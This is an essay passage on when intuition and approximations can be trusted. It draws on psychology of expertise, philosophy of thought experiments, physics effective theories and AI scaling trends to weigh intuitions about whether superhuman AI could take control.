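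Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to use surveys like this one to price the damage, so evidence that such surveys are unreliable would have helped it. The researchers say Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or how they carried out the studies. Defenders of the method object that critics rely on too few experiments. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, as the bird survey did. Some newer results are less stark. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes, and their first analysis did not clearly show whether size mattered.

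The bird survey also differs from the growth experiments in that no one can calculate the right payment. A shopper may want to stop a cruel practice, have $25 to spare, and offer it whatever the number of birds. Each shopper also saw only one number, so no one could notice that another group was offering the same money for a hundred times as many birds. Payments were already flat from 2,000 birds upward, and a person can see that many on one lake, so the insensitivity does not require an enormous number.

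### A boundary or a habit?

A few sentences of instruction reduced these errors in work by Lammers and colleagues, which suggests that the errors don't mark a fixed boundary of human thought. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* reports a similar benefit from a short educational message in Germany. Brief training also improves estimates of large numbers, according to *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise*, though the studies it cites tested people immediately afterward. It also helps to compare large numbers with familiar things, such as by noting that a million seconds is nearly 12 days and a billion seconds is almost 32 years.

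The best-known case of a helpful change of format involves probability. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, many people, including doctors, answer 95 percent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such problems are much easier when stated as frequencies. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive. So only about one in 51 people who test positive, or 2 percent, has the disease. In 1996 the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that about three quarters of students solved a frequency version, compared with about an eighth who solved the original wording.

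Cosmides and Tooby attributed the improvement to evolution, arguing that early humans could count events but never encountered percentages. Critics think the frequency version helps because it shows which group is part of which and requires less arithmetic. On either account, people could reason correctly about the problem once they had it in a suitable form.

People also make mistakes about ordinary objects at ordinary speeds. Around 1980, the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight, but many students drew a path that kept curving. The problem falls within Vollmer's mesocosm, and the students had watched balls roll since childhood. In later experiments, people who watched moving pictures of the ball were better at picking out the straight path. So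 format matters here too, and we can't judge from a problem's scale alone whether intuition will get it right.

### From quantities to minds

None of these experiments tested how well people predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do. Predicting what people will do from what they want and believe doesn't involve large numbers, so someone who puts a million in the middle of the number line may still be an excellent judge of character. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that intuition about minds fails once the minds become capable enough.

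They do bear on the parts of an argument about AI that involve quantities, such as how fast systems improve or how many copies of them a company can run. The engineer's first step, that companies will build systems more capable than any person, depends partly on these quantities. If she reads that some ability doubles every seven months and feels that it might be ten times as great in three and a half years, she is probably making the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found. She can check by counting the doublings. There are six, so if she accepts that the doubling will continue, she should raise her estimate to 64 times. She then knows both that her intuition was wrong and in which direction. But the calculation doesn't show whether a system that scores 64 times as high on some measure could outwit people, or would want to.

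She has no such correction for her fourth step, that more capable systems with conflicting goals will take control. These experiments do not show whether people overestimate or underestimate what a more capable mind would do. Even with plain quantities, people err in both directions, overestimating a million relative to a billion and underestimating the result of repeated doubling.

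## When does experience make intuition trustworthy?

Most people have watched objects roll and fall since childhood, yet many students draw the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Some nurses, by contrast, can tell that a newborn in intensive care has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Both groups have years of experience, so the difference must lie in the kind of experience.

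### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Daniel Kahneman's career centered on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, and Gary Klein's on professionals whose intuitions were right. They spent several years looking for where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed most of the time.

Klein's evidence came from fire commanders. He and his colleagues expected a commander to compare two plans, but most considered only one, which came to mind because of more than a decade of experience. The commander imagined carrying out the plan to see whether it would work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and turned to another only if he couldn't fix the first. The nurses also relied on patterns they had learned, though at first they could not say how they knew that a baby was ill. Researchers asked them about particular babies and used their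 answers to list warning signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Part of Kahneman's evidence was his own failure as a young man in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training through interviews and field tests. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well the man would do in training and in combat. The training school's figures showed the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

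Both men accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment that shows how narrow this skill is. Masters who glance at a board recall it better than novices if the position could occur in a real game, but not if the pieces are arranged randomly, because the familiar patterns are missing.

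### Valid cues and long practice

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably accompany whatever the person is judging. The person must also have learned to recognize those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Firefighters and nurses meet both conditions. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, and a baby shows signs of infection before she is obviously ill. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and daily feedback from prices, but they have almost no cues to learn. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

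Long-range political forecasters also seem to lack cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about 15 years and found that on long-term questions they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. They argue that if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. "Impossible" may be too strong, since Tetlock's result shows that the experts' knowledge did not help them but doesn't rule out that other knowledge could.

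A cue can be valid even if it only makes an outcome more likely. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets pay off on average. When the cues are weak, simple formulas often do better than people. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found the formula more accurate in 63, the human judge more accurate in 8, and little difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think formulas do better partly because they are consistent, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

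### Why confidence is no guide

People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Suppose they are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most people immediately think of a figure as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is a poor predictor of grades so many years later. The guess feels right because it matches what they were told. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even when the information is poor.

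According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90 percent sure are typically right only about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are an exception. In a 1977 study, it rained 90 percent of the time when they gave a 90 percent chance of rain.

So the engineer's strong feeling that an AI takeover is absurd is poor evidence that she is right, and the same goes for anyone who feels certain that a takeover is coming. Kahneman and Klein praise engineers for knowing the limits of their expertise. A structural engineer will send a client to a colleague who knows a different material better. But engineers probably learn this caution from clear feedback and direct penalties for mistakes, and the engineer in the example has had neither for her opinions about superhuman AI.

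### Which professions have good judgment?

By the early 1990s, some researchers had concluded that experts judge badly and others that they judge very well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Researchers on decision making had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at fields such as physics, where the subject matter holds still. Kahneman and Klein summarize his lists:

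| Quality of expert judgment | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

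Most of the professions with poor judgment have to predict what people will do. People read one another fairly well in everyday life, where feedback is faster and more complete. Someone who makes a tactless joke knows within a second or two that it has gone wrong, but an admissions officer waits years to see how a student turns out and never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

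Kahneman and Klein suspect that nearly every profession belongs in the last row. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst, who can learn to estimate what a company is worth but not whether its share price will rise next month. Both tasks use the same knowledge of the company, so success at one can easily make the analyst overconfident about the other. It is therefore better to ask whether a person is good at a particular task than whether she is an expert. An AI researcher, for instance, might be good at fixing a training run and poor at forecasting what AI will do in ten years.

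### Kind and wicked environments

People can learn the wrong lesson even from abundant feedback. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital became known for predicting typhoid fever by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is plentiful and accurate.

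Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where she applies what she has learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. They describe a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants. Several things can go wrong:

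- She hires only people with high scores, so she never sees how low scorers would have performed.
- The local university lowers its standards and the strongest candidates stop applying, but she doesn't know this.
- The people she hires get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is.
- She judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with the job.

More experience will not necessarily correct such errors. The manager could hire a thousand more people with high scores and still know nothing about how low scorers would perform. Hogarth and colleagues put predictions beyond the range of past data in the same class as this gap in her knowledge. According to the argument from range, intuitions about superhuman minds are such predictions. Even if the manager notices the gap, she still won't know whether low scorers would do better or worse than she expects.

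An environment can change without being wicked if the changes follow a pattern people have seen. Someone who has lived through several winters, for example, can predict the next one. People can also learn from simulations and from the experience of others. Pilots practice engine failures in simulators, and few people who avoid poisonous mushrooms have ever eaten one. But people learned which mushrooms were poisonous because someone ate them, and a simulator is only as good as its designers' knowledge of real aircraft. Nobody has such knowledge of an AI takeover, although some people hope that releasing AI systems in stages will provide feedback before mistakes become too harmful.

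### Do imagined cases lie outside the range?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about their own methods. They often test a theory by imagining a case and judging what is true in it. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such examples in 1963 to argue against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

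In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that philosophers should set aside most imagined cases. Experiments have found that people's judgments about such cases often depend on things that should not matter, such as their culture or the order in which they read the cases. Machery infers that these judgments are unreliable and that judgments about untested cases probably are too, so philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know it to be an exception. He thinks people are usually quite good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong, but that philosophers' cases are unusual and mix irrelevant details of the story with the point. The cases also separate features that normally go together. In the clock case, for example, someone is right without having used a dependable method.

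The strength of the experimental evidence depends on how large the effects are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of people call an act wrong when they read one story first, but only 40 percent do when they read another first. If the act is wrong, 30 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second are mistaken. If it isn't, 70 and 40 percent are. With groups of equal size, at least 45 percent of the answers are mistaken either way. But if 90 and 80 percent had called the act wrong, as few as 15 percent of the answers might be mistaken. Machery admits that the effects are rarely very large, though he argues that several can combine. He also found no sign that judgments about Gettier cases differ by culture or sex, although an earlier study had reported that East Asians were less likely than Westerners to share the usual judgment.

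### Can a source of evidence reveal its own mistakes?

Jonathan Weinberg, a philosopher who worked on that earlier study, raised a different worry in 2007. Every source of evidence makes mistakes, including eyesight, so mistakes alone are no reason to give one up. What matters, he argued, is whether people can detect and correct them. He called a source "hopeful" to the extent that they can, and Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, sets out his four tests:

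1. Other sources can confirm what it tells people, as touch can confirm sight.
2. It gives much the same answer to different people and at different times.
3. People can tell when it is likely to fail, as they know not to trust their eyes in a dark room.
4. Science can explain how it works.

Weinberg thinks that philosophers' use of intuition about far-fetched cases does badly on all four, though he exempts logic, mathematics and the ordinary use of concepts. The blog post *The Reliability of Case Judgments* illustrates the problem with a child's first idea of a fish, which may wrongly include dolphins. Experience of real animals can correct that idea, but a philosopher who only reflects on her concepts has nothing to check them against.

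Perrin objects that eyesight fails these tests too. People check their senses mainly with other senses, and a color-blind man and his friend disagree about the color of a red fire engine. But this example seems to support Weinberg, since people discover color blindness by comparing what they see with what others see. Perrin adds that philosophers know when their intuitions are foggy, because they describe some as strong and others as unclear. If Kahneman and Klein are right about confidence, how clear an intuition feels is a much less reliable sign of possible error than a dark room is for eyesight.

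Seeger raises a better objection in *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, arguing that the first test is ambiguous. If it requires direct confirmation by another source, the intuitions behind logic fail it as well. If success in other fields is enough, as Weinberg allows for mathematics, some philosophical intuitions may pass. Seeger's best example is the distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated it with a toy sieve that lets only the smallest balls through, all of which happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but the sieve selects *for* smallness, not greenness. Biologists have found the distinction useful for explaining traits that spread only because they accompany helpful ones. Seeger also cites moral intuitions, which guide the law, but this example is weaker because people use moral intuitions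 to judge whether the law is working.

### Is there a special faculty to distrust?

Timothy Williamson and Herman Cappelen deny that philosophers rely on a special faculty of intuition. In Williamson's view, someone who judges the clock case uses the same skills as someone who judges that she would have caught the train if she had left earlier. If those skills are good enough for daily life, they can provide knowledge in philosophy too. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* defends a similar position, on the grounds that some Gettier cases are quite mundane.

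Machery agrees that there is no special faculty, so the dispute is about whether ordinary judgment fails when a case is odd. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, thinks that oddness alone does not make it fail. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but anyone can judge that one is running or looks ill. Machery replies that color makes no difference to such judgments. Cappelen then imagines a room containing two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey elephant. Seven more orange elephants enter. It is easy to count the orange elephants now in the room, even though the question is about color.

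Cappelen's elephants show that a new case can be easy, since we count them the same way we count anything with clear edges. The example is a weaker reply to Machery's point about features that normally go together. People may judge knowledge partly by whether someone is right and has good reasons, and in the clock case someone meets both conditions without using a dependable method. Cappelen says his objection extends to such cases but leaves the reader to work out how. So a new case seems risky when it separates features that the judgment relies on finding together, and fairly safe when it differs only in other ways.

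### A checklist for any intuition

These findings give five questions to ask about an intuition, whoever has it. The table compares a nurse who thinks a newborn has an infection with a trader who thinks a share price will rise.

| Question | The nurse | The trader |
|---|---|---|
| Are there stable cues? | Yes, early signs of illness | Almost none that the price doesn't already reflect |
| Has the person had long practice? | Yes, with many sick babies | Yes, often for decades |
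| Is the feedback quick, clear and representative? | Mostly, from blood tests and the baby's condition | It is quick, but luck drives most of it |
| Is the new case similar to the old ones in the ways that matter? | Usually, but not if she moves to an adult ward | Perhaps, until the market changes |
| Can the person notice errors? | Yes, because the blood test doesn't depend on her impression | She can see losses, but may mistake luck for skill |

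Practice can't make up for a lack of stable cues, as the trader's case shows. Even with stable cues, an intuition can fail if those cues aren't connected to the outcome in the same way in the new case, as when a nurse looks for a newborn's symptoms in an adult. Either problem is a reason to trust an intuition less, but doesn't show that it is false.

The engineer's intuition about ordinary programs passes most of these tests, since she uses such programs every day and soon notices when they misbehave. How far she can trust that intuition about systems more capable than any person depends mainly on whether those systems resemble ordinary programs in relevant ways.

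## How do physicists find where an approximation breaks down?

Deciding whether a new case resembles the old ones in relevant ways usually takes judgment, but physicists can often use a number instead. For example, a surveyor may treat the ground as flat. If she sights along a level line for a distance *d*, the Earth's surface drops below the line by about *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, roughly 6,400 kilometers. The drop is less than a millimeter over 100 meters, 8 centimeters over a kilometer and 8 meters over 10 kilometers. She can work out beforehand how far she can rely on the approximation.

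As a share of the distance, her error is half of *d*/*R*. The ratio *d*/*R* is an expansion parameter, a number without units whose size indicates how wrong an approximation is. Because it has no units, it is the same in miles as in kilometers. It is called an expansion parameter because the exact answer can be expanded into the simple answer multiplied by the sum of 1 and a series of corrections in rising powers of the parameter. If the parameter is small, each correction is much smaller than the one before, and the first accounts for nearly all of the error.

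### Fast objects and wide swings

Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Einstein's theory of relativity gives a larger value, which for speeds below the speed of light *c* is

½*mv*² × (1 + ¾(*v*/*c*)² + ⅝(*v*/*c*)⁴ + …).

The expansion parameter is *v*/*c*, or its square. The table compares the first correction with the full difference between the two theories.

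| Speed as a share of light speed | First correction | Full excess over Newton's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (the Earth in its orbit) | 0.00000075% | 0.00000075% |
| 0.1 | 0.75% | 0.76% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 220% |

For the Earth, Newtonian mechanics is off by less than one part in a hundred million. Physicists can use the first correction to find where the approximation starts to fail, but near the speed of light the correction is too inaccurate to estimate how large the error is.

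The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to make one full swing is 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula doesn't include the width of the swing, and Galileo believed that wide and narrow swings take equally long. But the formula is exact only if the pull back toward the center grows in proportion to the angle. The pull grows more slowly, so wide swings take longer. The first correction adds a fraction *θ*²/16 to the formula's time, where *θ* is the largest angle from the vertical in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). This correction is about 0.2 percent at 10 degrees and 15 percent at 90 degrees, where later corrections raise the total to about 18 percent.

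An error of 0.2 percent doesn't matter to someone pushing a child on a swing, but a clock built without correcting for it would lose nearly three minutes a day.

### A warning inside the theory

In these examples physicists already have the better theory, so they can calculate the error of the simpler one. At the frontier of research they have no better theory, but the theory they have sometimes predicts something impossible.

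The physicist Enrico Fermi published such a theory in 1934. It describes the weak force, which causes a kind of radioactivity in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and a very light particle called an antineutrino. Fermi treated this as an event at a single point, with one constant, *G*, for the strength of the force. The theory matched the rates of slow radioactive decays well. But it also implies that the chance of two particles interacting when they collide keeps growing with their energy. Cowan, in *PH4442 Advanced Particle Physics*, a university lecture course, puts the point where this chance exceeds 100 percent at about 300 GeV. (An electron volt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains from one volt, and a GeV is a billion of them.)

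Physicists can estimate where the approximation breaks down from *G*, which is about 0.0000117 per GeV squared. Multiplying *G* by the square of an energy *E* gives a pure number that is tiny at 1 GeV and reaches 1 at about 290 GeV, which is roughly where the approximation fails. Physicists can measure *G* in decays that release less than a thousandth of that energy, so they can make the estimate without experiments near 290 GeV.

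The calculation includes only the simplest way for the particles to interact. Cowan considers adding the more complicated ways, but this makes the answer infinite, and the technique that removes such infinities from the theory of electricity and magnetism does not work here. The solution was a new particle, the W boson, which carries the force between the others. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found it in 1983, with a mass equivalent to about 80 GeV. At energies far below that, the W's effect is almost the same as if the particles interacted at a single point, as in Fermi's theory. The error of Fermi's theory is roughly (*E*/80)², with *E* in GeV, or about 1 percent at 8 GeV.

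An impossible prediction shows that a theory must fail by a certain point, but the theory may fail much sooner. Someone who trusted Fermi's theory up to 300 GeV would have made large errors well below that energy.

### No warning at all

Newtonian mechanics contains no sign of where it breaks down. According to Newton's laws, a rocket that keeps accelerating at the rate of a falling stone will pass the speed of light in a little under a year. Nothing odd happens in the equations at that point, because they include no speed limit.

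Newton's laws of motion don't include Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. As a rough test, these effects can be ignored when an object's mass, multiplied by its speed and the size of the region it moves in, is much larger than the constant. For a thrown ball the product is about 10³³ times larger than the constant, and for an electron in a hydrogen atom it is smaller. Newton could not have made this comparison, because the constant was unknown until 1900, when Max Planck introduced it to fit measurements of the light from hot objects.

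Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, makes the same point about Newton's theory of gravity. The theory contains two masses and a constant for the strength of gravity, and no combination of these gives a distance at which the theory should fail. To get such a distance, a physicist has to add a speed. The force becomes infinite when the distance between two bodies is zero, but Rivat does not think this usefully shows where the theory fails, since experimenters can only study bodies some distance apart.

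Carroll (2021) adds in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that before the experiments, nobody could tell even what kind of situation would make Newton's theory of gravity fail. It might have failed where gravity was very strong or very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong.

Even a measured error can be hard to interpret. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The modern figure for the excess is about a hundredth of a degree per century. He reasonably suspected an unseen planet, because he had correctly predicted Neptune from similar irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. No such planet exists, and in 1915 Einstein explained the excess with general relativity, his theory of gravity. The relevant expansion parameter for Mercury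 is only about one in 20 million, but the effect builds up with every orbit.

Intuition, like Newton's mechanics, seems able to fail without any sign that it has failed. People can feel just as sure when they are wrong, as Kahneman did about his officer candidates.

### Writing the limit into the theory

Since the 1970s, physicists have known how to build theories with explicit limits. An effective field theory describes only what happens below a chosen energy, called the cutoff, and represents the influence of everything above it by a few measured constants. In particle physics, high energies correspond to short distances, so such a theory also leaves out details below a certain size. Similarly, engineers designing a water pipe use the measured density and viscosity of water and ignore its molecules.

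Rivat shows how this works by rebuilding Newton's theory of gravity, pretending not to know Einstein's. The physicist supposes that the theory fails at some unknown short distance *r*₀ and multiplies Newton's force by

1 + *a*₁(*r*₀/*r*) + *a*₂(*r*₀/*r*)² + *a*₃(*r*₀/*r*)³ + …,

where *r* is the distance between the bodies and experiments fix the numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Suppose these numbers are all close to 1. If *r* is 100 times *r*₀, the first correction is 1 percent and the second is 0.01 percent, so a measurement or two is enough for accurate predictions. If *r* equals *r*₀, every correction is as large as the first. The physicist would then need to measure infinitely many numbers before she could predict anything.

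For Rivat this pattern distinguishes effective theories from others: the mathematics itself has to get worse in a regular way as the limit approaches, and merely stating that the theory applies only at large distances isn't enough. The mathematics doesn't supply the value of *r*₀, so physicists have to find it from measurements at larger distances, assuming that numbers such as *a*₁ are neither huge nor tiny. In this case *r*₀ is the radius to which a body would have to shrink to become a black hole, about 3 kilometers for the Sun.

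Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, thinks that interpreting an effective theory means asking what the world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true. Effective theories help to answer this because they contain "formal signposts" that show where people should and should not trust them. Some other philosophers regard effective theories as makeshifts, and think that interpreting a theory means asking what the world would be like if the theory were true at every scale. Williams thinks this is the wrong question to ask of theories that physicists know to be limited.

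Physicists can also change their assumptions about what happens beyond the cutoff and see which predictions stay the same. In *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, Williams gives an example from computer calculations that replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. A simple calculation meant to describe one kind of particle on such a grid ends up describing 16. The 15 extra kinds depend on the spacing of the grid and on how the physicist set it up, while the intended particle does not. Williams concludes that there is little reason to believe the extra kinds exist.

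The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has pointed out a weakness in this check. Physicists can vary their assumptions only among theories they know how to write down, and the correct theory may not be one of them. In *Philosophical Foundations of Effective Field Theories*, Rivat and Grinbaum (2019) find that the success of effective theories gives no convincing reason either to expect a final theory of physics or to give up hope of one. Physicists can know where a theory works and still know very little about what lies beyond that range.

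### Why everyday physics looks secure

Carroll uses effective field theory to argue that physicists already know the basic rules for the particles and forces underlying everyday life. He is referring to the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every known force except gravity, combined with general relativity for weak gravity. His claim excludes black holes, the early universe and dark matter, and he says that understanding particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics.

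The parameter that matters is the energy of each particle in a collision, measured as if the colliding particles were moving toward a common center. A speeding train has a lot of energy in total but little per particle. Carroll gives these figures:

| Case | Energy per particle |
|---|---|
| A proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV |
| The bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| A fusion reaction between two forms of hydrogen | 18 million eV |
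| His generous upper bound for everyday life | 1 billion eV |
| The energy up to which experiments have tested the theory | 100 billion eV |

Everyday life therefore lies inside the tested range by a factor of at least 100. If the theory's unknown coefficients are of order 1, corrections from undiscovered physics are proportional to powers of a ratio no larger than one hundredth.

Carroll also considers whether an unknown particle could affect everyday objects at low energies. He argues that any particle able to push electrons around should also appear when electrons collide with their antimatter counterparts. Experiments at CERN counted the kinds of light particle that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos do. The result, 2.984 ± 0.008, fits the three known kinds of neutrino and rules out a fourth kind of such particle. Neutrinos themselves hardly affect people. About 10²¹ of them pass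 through a human body in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with it. Similarly, any new force must be weaker than gravity at distances of more than a tenth of a millimeter.

Carroll does not call this a proof. It assumes, among other things, that forces depend on the particles present and not on their overall arrangement. His argument would not rule out a force that a human brain produced but a melon made of the same particles did not. He knows of no careful investigation of that possibility, and sees little reason to expect such a force.

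His argument gives grounds for trusting a theory in untested situations, as long as the energy is in the tested range. A chemist can mix two substances for the first time and be confident that no new force will appear, because the theory shows that the energy is what matters, and the new mixture's energy is in the same range as the old ones'. Nobody has written down a comparable theory of human intuition.

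### An alarm that may have been false

Built-in limits can also be unreliable. *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics* (Koberinski, 2024) describes two conflicting estimates, both from effective field theory, of where the Standard Model fails. If the numbers in the model are of ordinary size, a Higgs boson mass of 125 GeV suggests that the model should start to fail at around 1,000 GeV, or at a million GeV on looser assumptions. Many physicists therefore expected CERN's accelerator to find new particles soon after the Higgs, but it did not. Very precise measurements suggest instead that the model holds well beyond a million GeV.

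Koberinski infers that whatever replaces the Standard Model will probably not be an effective field theory. A more common response is to give up the assumption that the unknown numbers are of ordinary size, but physicists need some such assumption to estimate where a theory will fail. The mistake barely weakens Carroll's conclusion, because the theory has worked better than expected and everyday energies are far below the disputed ones. But it shows that an estimate of a theory's limit is itself a prediction and can be wrong.

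### What the method needs

To find a limit in this way, physicists need a measurable parameter, a known form of error, and tests near the edge.

Physicists can use the parameter to measure how far a new case is from the old ones, but it has to be the right parameter. An object's color and price can be measured exactly, but neither helps predict when Newton's formula will fail. Size would be misleading too, because the enormous Earth obeys the formula almost exactly, while a tiny electron in an accelerator does not.

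The form of the error is how it grows with the parameter. The error in Newton's formula for energy grows with the square of the speed, so it is about a hundred times as large at ten times the speed. Without this rule, a physicist who found an error of 0.01 percent at one speed could not tell whether to expect 0.1 percent or 50 percent at ten times that speed.

Physicists have to test an approximation near the edge of the range where it works, because errors far inside that range are too small to notice. For a car on a highway, Newton's formula is wrong by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so experiments with cars would never have exposed the problem. In 1964 the physicist William Bertozzi accelerated electrons to various energies, timed them over a path of about 8 meters, and checked their energy by measuring how much they heated a metal disc. By Newton's formula, the most energetic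 ones should have traveled at more than seven times the speed of light. As nearly as he could measure, they traveled at the speed of light, which is what relativity predicts for that energy. Locating the limits of intuition about AI in the same way would require a parameter to measure and test cases extreme enough for the errors to show.

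## Is there a measure that would show where intuition about AI fails?

To apply the physicists' method to AI, researchers would need a number that rises as people's judgments about AI systems get worse. They already track several that might work, such as how much computing goes into a system, how long a job it can finish and how fast it works. But they designed these to describe AI systems rather than how well people judge them.

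### Computing power and prediction error

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct piece. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls steadily as compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, rises. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent, and some of the trends they found held over a ten-million-fold range.

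Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text it learns from. The last two terms resemble a physicist's corrections because they shrink in a regular way as *N* and *D* grow. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion adjustable values and learned from 300 billion pieces of text, for which the formula gives 1.99. Chinchilla used about as much compute but had a quarter as many values and learned from nearly five times as much text, for which the formula gives 1.94, and it was the better model. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra compute on larger models, which was poor advice even though it was based on a pattern that fitted a huge range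 of cases.

The formula also doesn't show what a model can do. The fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct piece of text a probability of just over 14 percent instead of just under 14 percent. Nobody could have worked out from this that Chinchilla would score 67.6 percent on an exam in 57 subjects where Gopher scored 60. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

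Many curves of this kind bend. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues fitted them with a formula that joins several power laws with smooth breaks. This formula extrapolated better than a single power law. But data from well before a sharp break contain little sign of it, just as slow objects gave Newton no sign of a speed limit.

Developers have since also improved their systems by letting models reason for longer before answering and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Loss on ordinary text does not capture these gains, so it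 is a poorer guide to ability now than it was in 2022.

### The length of the tasks an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to useful ability. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as how long a task takes humans when the system is expected to complete it half the time. The AI typically finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

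In a simple version of METR's model, a system with time horizon *h* has odds of success on a task of length *t* equal to

(*h*/*t*)^*k*,

where *k* is the same for every system. If *k* is 1, the system has a one in three chance on a task twice as long as its horizon, and an 80 percent chance on a task a quarter as long. The ratio *t*/*h* has no units and indicates how likely the system is to fail, so it plays much the same part as the surveyor's *d*/*R*.

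GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 600 times as long as GPT-4's horizon. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the rate METR found in 2025 for the previous six years, it would have grown less than a hundredfold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

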